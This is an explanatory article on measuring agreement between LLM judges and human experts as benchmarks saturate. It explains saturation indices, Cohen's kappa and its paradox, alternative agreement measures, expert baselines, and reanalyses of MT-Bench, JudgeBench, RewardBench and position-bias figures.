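# Agreement between LLM judges and human experts as benchmarks saturate

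## Saturated benchmarks, model graders and measures of agreement

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade the output of an AI system. It reads a task with one or more answers and returns a verdict, such as a score, a preference, or a pass or fail. Developers and researchers use LLM judges because much of what they now want from AI models, such as a usable legal memo or safe advice about a rash, has no answer key that a simple program could check, and expert grading is slow and expensive. The practice assumes that the judge's verdicts can stand in for the experts'. Researchers can test this by having both grade the same answers and measuring how often they agree. However, the result depends heavily on which measure of agreement they use and what they compare it with, and some common choices make a judge look better than it is.

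### When a benchmark stops separating models

The older way to compare models is to give them a benchmark with fixed answers and score each model by the share of questions it gets right. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a sense of how many tests are saturated or close to it. It lists the new model at 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a collection of research-level mathematics problems, which leaves later models little room to improve. Tier 4 still separates the models below the top. The same table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, that separation has disappeared, with six models from three companies scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%.

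OpenAI also lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize treats the first set of results as a comparison of models through the same plain interface, and the second as a measure of how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for the second purpose but far from saturated for the first.

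Judging whether a benchmark has saturated requires accounting for noise as well as scores, because a two-point gap between models is more likely to be noise on fifty questions than on five thousand. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the top models tie at a low level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Human performance is not part of the definition, and a benchmark can still rank models that all outperform people.

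The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. The standard error is based on the usual formula for a proportion, √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n questions, but with √n in place of n so that a few very large test sets do not dominate the comparison.

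That change makes a large difference for GPQA Diamond. The five best scores in OpenAI's table range from 93.7% to 96.0%, a gap of 2.3 points. With the square root of 198, the standard error of the gap is about 8.3 points and the index is 0.93, in the highest of the five classes. With the full 198, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the index 0.34, which counts only as moderate. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root when they found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. When they switched to the full n, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same class. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends on using the square root of n.

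Benchmarks with larger test sets resisted saturation better. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, at 54.5% of those more than five years old against 42.9% of those released in the past two years. The age trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age and test-set size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the factors. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better than others of comparable age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because the sample had only four private benchmarks. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed ones.

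One response to saturation is to write harder questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined individual tasks with a statistical model that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, while a harder group still distinguished between models. This approach works as long as someone can write harder questions with checkable answers. The other response is to test models on the kind of work people use them for, where quality has no obvious ceiling and there is no answer key. One example in OpenAI's table is HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical answers on which Astra scored 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5%. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. A lead of two or three points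 is meaningful only if GPT-5.4's grades agree closely enough with clinicians' and don't favour one model's writing style. The noise formula above does not help here either, because Akhtar and colleagues designed it for scores like accuracy. They note that judge-based evaluations need their own variance estimates.

### Forms of LLM judge

In a pairwise comparison, the judge is given two answers to the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. The judge doesn't have to apply a rating scale, and enough comparisons can be combined into a ranking of models. However, the better of two answers can still be bad, and the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 45 for ten models. The order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice. Researchers measure this position bias by swapping the two answers and counting how often the choice changes.

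A judge that gives single scores reads one answer and gives it a number. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, for example, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had a judge rate business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria. One call per answer is cheap, and scores from different weeks are comparable in principle. However, judges tend to bunch their scores on a few values, which leaves many answers tied. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of speaking tests for language learners, reports this problem and cites work in which pairwise comparison agreed markedly better with human marks. Single scores also leave room for verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. Padding an answer and scoring it again can reveal this bias.

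The coarsest form of grading is pass or fail. In *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests how easily adversarial prompts push models into bad behaviour, each judge decides whether a response violates a description of what the model should have done. Rubric grading combines many such decisions into a finer score. An expert writes a list of criteria, often with weights, the judge checks the answer against each one, and a program adds up the points. The rubric contains much of the expertise, so the judge only has to make small decisions. However, a rubric cannot reward or penalise anything its writer did not foresee.

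Any of these forms can include a reference answer, which is a correct or exemplary answer shown alongside the one under review. The judge's task is then close to matching one answer against the other. Without a reference, the judge has to detect mistakes unaided, and one that could not have solved the problem may well accept a wrong solution. However, using a reference can cause a good answer to lose marks because it takes a different approach.

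The form of a judgment determines which measures of agreement suit it. Preferences and pass/fail verdicts are categories, whereas scores are points on an ordered scale.

### Measuring agreement on categories

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but its major flaw is that two raters who both pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if neither has read the answers.

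Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that the raters' habits would produce by chance and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To calculate chance agreement, researchers multiply the share of items to which one rater gives a verdict by the share to which the other gives it, then add up the products for all possible verdicts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

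Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers and agree on 86. If each passes 50, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for passes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for fails, or 0.50, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.72. If each passes 90, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.04/0.18 = 0.22. The table compares the two cases on these and other measures.

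| | Each passes 50 of 100 | Each passes 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both pass | 43 | 83 |
| Answers both fail | 43 | 3 |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity (bad answers the judge fails) | 86% | 30% |
| Specificity (good answers the judge passes) | 86% | 92% |

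Statisticians have long called the drop in the right-hand column the kappa paradox. In the extreme case, where one rater gives every item the same label, chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero, however many items match. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, and kappa was 0.00. Safety evaluation has the same problem because nearly all labels can be the same, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives percent agreement beside the chance-corrected measures.

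Some researchers switch to a measure that skew affects less. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, its estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. In the skewed case, chance agreement is then 0.18 instead of 0.82, and AC1 is 0.83. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal behaviour, uses a prevalence-adjusted kappa that sets chance agreement at one over the number of categories. With two categories, this kappa is twice the percent agreement minus 1.

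These repairs can hide a judge's failure to spot bad answers, as the last two rows of the table show. In the skewed case, the judge caught only three of the ten answers the expert failed, yet AC1 is 0.83. The low kappa at least partly reflects a real weakness, because spotting bad answers is the only hard part of grading this sample and the judge does it poorly. As models improve and most of their output becomes acceptable, more grading will resemble the skewed case in the right-hand column.

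Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. When the judge's task is to catch bad answers, sensitivity is the share of bad answers it rejects, and specificity is the share of good answers it accepts. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) does something similar for models that select relevant papers for a literature review. It uses AC1 for agreement but also counts "lost evidence", the relevant papers that a model wrongly excludes, because two models with similar overall scores can differ considerably on that count. Sensitivity and specificity both treat the expert's verdict as correct, which is a weakness where experts disagree. Sensitivity is also calculated from the bad answers alone, so it is imprecise when there are few of them. If a judge rejects three out of ten bad answers, the result is compatible with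 a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Verbal labels for kappa do not help much because papers apply them differently. *AdversaBench* describes 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, while Ozturk Birim and colleagues follow an older convention and describe 0.731 as substantial.

### Measuring agreement on scales

On a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is a smaller quarrel than a 1 against a 5, and plain kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit. The usual quadratic weight, as *PrivDev* (2026) writes it, is

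weight = 1 − (difference between the two scores / range of the scale)²

so that on a scale from 1 to 5 a difference of one point earns 0.94 of full agreement, two points 0.75, and four points nothing. Linear weights are stricter and give 0.75 for a difference of one. Among the geospatial models, where the disagreements on one dimension were all a single step apart, quadratic kappa came to 0.912. The measure handles two raters only, and its value depends on a choice of weights that readers may overlook. Nor does weighting cure the trouble with skew. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, two annotators gave identical scores on one criterion 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 with linear and quadratic weights alike.

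Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

where the expected figure comes from pairing the study's ratings at random across items. Alpha takes any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and has versions for categories and for ordered scales, which makes it the natural choice when different experts have graded different answers. Like kappa, it can turn an impressive percentage into a sober number. *Rating Roulette* (2025) computed both for human raters of chat answers and got 82.7% agreement with an alpha of 0.478.

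Alpha may be unsuitable for LLM judges. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that it assumes interchangeable raters who follow the same instructions and for whom no correct answer is known. It also suits random errors, which differ from one rating to the next. Language models tend to make systematic errors, repeating the same mistakes, which a measure of consistency cannot detect. Most researchers use alpha anyway. It does little harm as a description of how closely two sets of ratings match, but it does not show that the ratings are sound.

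The intraclass correlation, used for numerical ratings, is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters or from error. Its several versions can give very different values for the same data. One version describes the reliability of a single rater, and another that of the average of k raters, which is always higher. Some versions count it as error if one rater is consistently stricter, while others ignore this. An intraclass correlation is therefore hard to interpret if a paper doesn't state which version it used. A common version also assumes that every item has the same number of raters. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) applied it to film ratings, where some films had 5 ratings and others 583, and obtained 0.898, although the averages of two separate halves of the raters correlated at only 0.728.

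Rank correlations compare the order of scores and ignore their values. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two raters' rankings of the items, and Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of items that both put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. If a judge gives every answer one point less than the expert does, both measures equal 1. They therefore suit comparisons of models, where only the order matters, but not decisions about whether an answer reaches a pass mark. Ties are a second weakness. A rater who grades 100 answers on a five-point scale must give at least 20 of them the same score, and statisticians dispute how well rank measures handle this. A narrow range of quality is a third, because there is little order to find when all the answers are good. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, addresses these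 problems by reporting several figures together: correlations, the share of scores that match exactly or within one point, and the average signed difference between judge and human, which is a simple check for leniency.

### Single answers, whole models, and what a rating measures

A judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank models well. If its score for a typical answer is off by one point, up or down at random, the error in a model's average over 400 answers shrinks to about 0.05. System-level agreement, which compares the averages or rankings of whole models, therefore usually looks better than item-level agreement, which compares scores on single outputs. But averaging reduces only random error. If a judge adds half a point to every long answer, a model that writes long answers keeps that half point however large the test is.

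System-level figures also rest on few cases. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three LLM judges rate the behaviour of 25 models on five traits such as caution and verbosity. People agreed modestly on single responses, with intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.43. Each model's human score averaged a median of 37 ratings, but the reliability of those averages was only 0.31 to 0.62. The human and judge averages correlated at 0.51 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66). Part of the difficulty may be that the models behave alike, a problem that saturation makes worse. A judge that cannot order the top three models will still produce a high system-level correlation on a list with many weak models, because ranking a strong model above a weak one is easy.

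A rating is reliable if it repeats and valid if it measures what it should. Test-retest reliability, how often a judge gives the same verdict on the same item twice, is easy to measure but is weak evidence of validity. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet repeatedly label sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first. Its labels agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.96, but its majority label agreed with the human majority at 0.72. Contreras found a more extreme example in a questionnaire that asks models about their own behaviour. The models' answers had reliabilities of 0.93 and above but correlated at 0.09 with how people rated the same models.

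Agreement with experts is better evidence of a judge's validity than repeatability, but it is not proof. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human ratings on 20 datasets. They warn that people and models may agree because they share a bias. For example, a confident tone could impress both. On graded tasks, all of the models, which are now old, correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that both non-experts and models may rely on surface features. Whatever the reason, agreement with crowd workers does not show that a judge would agree with specialists.

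### The expert baseline

Experts disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with them means little without an expert baseline, which is the level of agreement among experts on the same items. To evaluate *DeepSurvey* (2026), a system that writes surveys of scientific literature, human experts and an LLM judge chose the better of two surveys or declared a tie. The average kappa was 0.646 between the judge and one expert, and 0.696 between two experts. A random judge got about zero. The two averages are comparable because each measures agreement between pairs of individual raters, and they show that the judge agreed with experts slightly less than the experts agreed with one another.

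Many studies measure a judge's agreement with the average or majority verdict of a panel, then compare it with the agreement between pairs of experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, checks its judge against the pooled label of five annotators and compares the result with the ten kappas between pairs of annotators. This favours the judge, because averaging removes most of the panel members' individual quirks, so both humans and models agree more easily with the pooled verdict than with a single expert.

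How much easier follows from a short piece of reasoning. Suppose that each rating consists of a consensus value for the item plus some noise that belongs to the rater, that the noises are independent, and that all raters are about equally noisy. Let r be the average correlation between two raters. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of the mean of k raters:

Rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

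A single rater correlates with the consensus value at √r, and the panel's mean correlates with it at √Rₖ. An outside rater and the panel have only the consensus in common, so that rater should correlate with the panel's mean at √(r·Rₖ). A perfect judge, which always returned the consensus value, would correlate with the panel's mean at only √Rₖ. A judge's correlation with an average can therefore be compared with two values, √(r·Rₖ) for an outside rater and √Rₖ for a perfect judge.

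The reasoning holds up on real data from the language-learner study, in which 80 raters scored fluency. Single-rater reliability was 0.371, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.979 for the mean of all 80 raters and predicts that one rater will correlate with that mean at 0.60. The measured correlation was 0.62, and a perfect scorer would reach 0.99, so 0.371 would be far too low a bar for a machine.

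*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) expresses the same ceiling in terms of variances, as √(V/(V + v/n)), where V is the variance of true quality across items, v is the average variance among raters on one item, and n is the number of ratings per item. Cumlin derived a version that allows the number of raters and the amount of noise to vary between items, and showed how it helps with diagnosis. A program that predicts speech quality correlated at 0.873 with listeners' ratings, where the ceiling was 0.954. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling to 0.701, so the ratings explain part of the drop, but the program could still improve considerably.

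One can also measure the baseline directly, without the formula, by correlating each rater with the mean of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses this baseline alongside the stricter ceiling for a perfect predictor. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge correlated with the group's mean better than 29 of 36 participants did, and about as well as the average of two random participants. The judge therefore did better than a typical single rater but much worse than a panel would. Averaging several runs of the judge helped only a little, as one would expect if its errors are mostly systematic.

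The correction can overturn a conclusion. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) reanalyzes a study in which nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median score, while the students had 0.23 among themselves, so the judge seemed to do better. But a held-out student compared with the median of the other eight reached 0.40. Comparing judge-student pairs with student-student pairs also put the judge behind, at 0.11 against 0.18. Neither gap is statistically significant, so these comparisons remove the judge's apparent advantage but don't show that it did worse than the students. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) reached only 0.17 to 0.19 on the same code, significantly below 0.40.

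Items on which people disagree can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues split their sentence pairs by how far the annotators agreed. Over all pairs, the judge looked as good as a human, with 0.72 against 0.70. On pairs where the annotators were unanimous, it reached only 0.83 against their 1.00. On the most disputed pairs, it appeared to beat them by a wide margin, with 0.37 against 0.04. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern on disputed summaries of code, then put a human rater in the judge's place. That rater led the other raters by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, about as much as the 0.43 by which GPT-4-turbo had led on both. Selecting items on which certain people disagree guarantees that those people will look bad on them, and any outsider will look good by comparison. A single overall score combines the judge's shortfall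 on unanimous items with its apparent lead on disputed ones, so the judge looks better when a dataset contains many disputed items.

### Sixteen managers and one judge

The study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues shows several of these problems. Sixteen practising managers and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated ten business decisions written by an AI model from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The average correlation between two managers' ratings was 0.158, while the judge's ratings correlated at 0.715 with the mean of all sixteen managers' ratings. The researchers concluded that the judge aligns with expert opinion more consistently than any single expert aligns with another. That is too strong even on their own figures, since one pair of managers reached 0.88. Their main comparison is also between unlike measures, because it sets the correlation between two individuals against the correlation between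 the judge and a group average.

With r = 0.158 and k = 16, the reliability of the managers' mean is 2.528/3.37, or 0.75. The figures then compare as follows.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One manager with another, on average | 0.158 |
| One manager with the mean of 16 others (estimate) | about 0.34 |
| The judge with the mean of the 16 managers | 0.715 |
| A perfect judge with that mean (estimate) | about 0.87 |

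The correct threshold for the judge is therefore 0.34, more than twice the published one, and the judge still exceeds it. By the same reasoning, the judge would be as good as the average of about eleven managers, whereas the GPT-5 judge of advertisements was as good as the average of two. Such a strong result is a reason to examine the sample.

The correlation of 0.715 is based on 40 ratings, but these cover only ten decisions, each rated on four criteria, and ratings of the same text are unlikely to be independent. If all 40 were independent, a rough 95% interval for the correlation would run from 0.52 to 0.84. If they were only as informative as ten independent ratings, it would run from 0.15 to 0.93, and the typical manager's 0.34 would fall well within it. The correct interval is somewhere between these two. The correlations for single criteria range from 0.530 for how actionable a decision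 is to 0.915 for the quality of its justification. Each is based on ten points, and the lowest is not statistically significant.

The managers' low agreement may also reflect how little their scores varied, not only real differences of opinion. They gave high marks to nearly everything, averaging 4.58 out of 5, which left few differences between responses for two managers to agree on. The judge averaged 3.53, about a point lower, and came within one point of the managers' mean on only 57.5% of the observations. It may have ranked the decisions in roughly the right order, but its scores differ from those managers would give. If a company set the passing score at 4, the judge and the managers would often disagree about what passes. The researchers then used the judge as their main measure of quality for all 90 responses in the study.

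Cumlin advises having at least 50 items with three or more ratings each before estimating a ceiling of this kind. The managers' study had more raters than it needed and too few items. Its 640 ratings could have covered 40 decisions with four managers on each. That would have given four times as many independent cases, but it would have lowered the ceiling for a perfect judge to about 0.65, because a mean over four managers is noisier than a mean over sixteen.

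## Chat answers: from one judge in 2023 to twenty-one in 2026

By 2023 people clearly preferred chat assistants to the base models they were built on, but the two scored nearly the same on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Measuring the preference directly required people to compare answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could make the comparisons instead. They reported that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and LLM judges became a standard tool.

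### Fifty-eight labelers and GPT-4

MT-Bench is a benchmark of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite a travel blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, and judges compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed.

The 58 human judges were mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. MT-Bench therefore measures agreement with educated, careful readers rather than with specialists in the subjects of the questions.

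| | First answers | Follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, ties counted | 66% | 66% |
| Two people, ties counted | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4 and a person, ties dropped | 85% | 85% |
| Two people, ties dropped | 81% | 82% |

The well-known claim that GPT-4 agreed with people more than they agreed with one another rests on the last two rows, which exclude ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 was three points ahead on first answers and one point behind on follow-ups. Excluding ties cut the number of first-answer comparisons between GPT-4 and people from 1,343 to 859. The missing third were hard-to-call cases, in which either GPT-4's verdict or a person's was recorded as a tie. The researchers showed GPT-4 every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed, so the 85% leaves out the comparisons on which it was inconsistent.

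The comparison is fair in that both figures describe pairs of individual raters, but it doesn't show how much better a judge could have done. A judge would agree with the most votes by always giving the majority verdict, which on first answers matched 81% of individual votes with ties counted and 90% without. These ceilings are somewhat too high because each vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. Even so, GPT-4's 66% was close to a typical labeler's level and probably well below the ceiling.

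The way the votes were collected could have raised the agreement. When a labeler disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's explanation and let the labeler change the vote. Labelers found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The paper does not specify whether the published agreement uses the votes from before or after this step. Even if it uses the original votes, labelers who had read several of GPT-4's explanations may have started to apply its criteria to later questions.

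A second dataset without this feature, from Chatbot Arena, gave similar results. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On about 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time with ties counted and 87% with ties excluded.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers. The models' release dates range from April 2024 (Mixtral 8x22B) to March 2026 (GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7). They tested every judge on MT-Bench and on two later benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, whose labels mostly come from other sources.

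Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, wanted pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong in a way that is hard to see. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, puzzle, mathematics and programming questions several times each, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs consists of one right and one wrong answer by the same model. Style therefore gives little away, and no judge can favour its own answer over a rival's. The labels come from answer keys and test programs, with no human preference involved. (Norman and colleagues list creative writing among the subjects, but the benchmark has none.)

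In 2024, GPT-4o scored 56.6% on JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues describe as slightly better than random guessing. But they showed each pair of answers in both orders and marked contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that guessed independently each time would have scored about 25%.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. It tests reward models, which learn to predict the answers people prefer and supply the training signal for chat models. Nearly half of the prompts concern reasoning, pairing correct code with buggy code or a sound mathematical solution with a faulty one. Another quarter test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar. Only the remaining 814 are chat questions, and some of those are easy, such as choosing between an answer from GPT-4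 Turbo and one from the far weaker Alpaca 7B.

A program that loads the RewardBench pairs without shuffling them always shows the chosen answer first. The correct verdict is then the same for every item, so every judge's kappa is zero, an instance of the kappa paradox. Norman and colleagues therefore randomised the order, as the benchmark's own program for LLM judges does.

| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
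|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used | 2,391 | 350 | 2,981 |
| Source of labels | Human votes, ties allowed | Answer keys, no ties | Mostly correctness and safety, no ties |
| Exact match | 78.8% to 85.1% | 64.5% to 96.4% | 82.9% to 95.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.376 to 0.511 | 0.271 to 0.875 | 0.616 to 0.898 |
| Best judge by kappa | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a difference of 15 places (14 according to the abstract). MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench but fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked near the top on all three benchmarks.

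Part of this reshuffling is noise. On MT-Bench, the judges ranked fifth to seventeenth are within 0.035 of one another, while the standard error of a single kappa is roughly 0.015 even if all 2,391 comparisons are independent. Norman and colleagues publish no confidence intervals. But scores on JudgeBench are far more spread out, and the difference between Llama's 0.283 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.875 is much too large to be chance. A model can evidently share graduate students' preferences and still be unable to find the error in a wrong solution.

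Differences in how much the models could reason may also have affected the ranking. To keep conditions comparable, the researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that many recent models do before answering. However, they only capped it at 128 tokens for the two Gemini Pro models, and their configuration table lists no restriction for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B, two reasoning models that did much better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Reasoning makes a large difference on JudgeBench, where Tan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort. The 2026 results are therefore a lower bound for several of the judges, and some may have had an advantage over others.

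### Ties and the gap between 85% and 0.48

Norman and colleagues emphasize the gap between exact match and kappa most. On MT-Bench, a judge that matches the human label 85% of the time has a kappa of about 0.48. They conclude that exact match greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie).

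The reported agreement and kappa are inconsistent. With 85% agreement and a chance rate of one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78. The mismatch may come from ties. As the paper defines it, exact match leaves out every comparison that the human labeler called a tie. For kappa, the researchers compare the judge with the human label set and mention no such exclusion. If kappa includes the ties, the two figures describe different sets of comparisons.

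| Comparisons counted | Agreement | Chance rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Norman and colleagues explain it | 85% | one third | 0.78 |
| Ties dropped | 85% | one half | 0.70 |
| Ties kept | 66% | one third | 0.49 |

The 66% in the last row is the 2023 figure for GPT-4, because the 2026 paper does not give the judges' agreement with ties kept. That figure produces almost exactly the kappa the 2026 paper reports. On this reading, correcting for chance accounts for about 15 of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48, and the treatment of ties accounts for the other 22.

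An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people call 25 of 100 comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly between the first and second answers. A judge matches them on 64 of the 75 decided comparisons, or 85%. But it declares eight ties, only three of which match people's. Its overall agreement is 67%, chance agreement is about 37%, and kappa is 0.48. The judge usually picks the answer people prefer, but it misses most of their ties.

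The other two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench, provide a check because their labels contain no ties. When two verdicts are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement minus 1, so the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the share of disagreements. On RewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4 matched 94.4% of the labels, so its kappa should be 0.888, and the reported value is 0.886. Averaged over all 21 judges, the predicted gap is 9 points on RewardBench and 21 on JudgeBench, and the reported gaps are 10 and 24. On MT-Bench, whose labels include ties, the same calculation predicts a gap of 17 points, but the reported gap is 39.

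A kappa of 0.48 also looks less worrying when compared with agreement between experts, which the paper does not report. The 2023 labelers agreed with one another 63% of the time on first answers and 67% on follow-ups, counting ties. If chance agreement is one third, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. Most of the 21 judges are in or near that range, which may also be why MT-Bench separates them so poorly. When single votes are the standard, a judge cannot agree with the labelers much more than they agree with one another, so MT-Bench is close to saturated as a test of judges.

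### Position bias

One measure of position bias is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Another is the share of all evaluations won by the answer shown first, minus one half. Each answer appears once in each position, so an unbiased judge that declares no ties would pick the answer shown first exactly half the time.

Flip rate and position bias can differ considerably. On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 had a flip rate of 18.1% but a position bias of only 0.020, because its flips in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had a similar flip rate of 18.9% but the highest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004) had the lowest. Newer models were not always less biased than older ones, as GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) both scored above the two-year-old GPT-4o (0.045).

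However, the larger bias values are hard to reconcile with the flip rates. Qwen's verdict changes on 18.9% of pairs when the answers are swapped. Even if it favoured the same position every time, that position would win twice on those pairs and once on the rest. This would give it 59% of the wins and a bias of 0.095, half the published value. For several judges, the published bias almost equals the flip rate (0.125 and 0.122 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.038 and 0.035 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). Norman and colleagues may have reported the difference between the two positions' shares of wins, which is twice the measure they define. Frequent tie verdicts could also distort the figure. The ranking of the judges is probably informative, but the absolute values should be treated with caution.

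Position bias also depends on the task and the prompt, so one measurement doesn't characterise a model. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but leaned towards the second on the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench, but strongly favoured the second answer on those summaries. Of the 908 comparisons where the order affected its verdict, it chose the second answer in both orders in 794 and the first in both orders in one.

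Flip rates vary just as much. GPT-oss 120B changed its verdict on 5.2% of MT-Bench pairs. Its flip rate was 24% in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), which made it choose between summaries without allowing ties. That was the lowest rate among four judges, and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 53%. Longer lists of candidates are also harder. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reordered sets of three or four answers, and most of its judges, which are now old models, gave the same verdict less than half the time.

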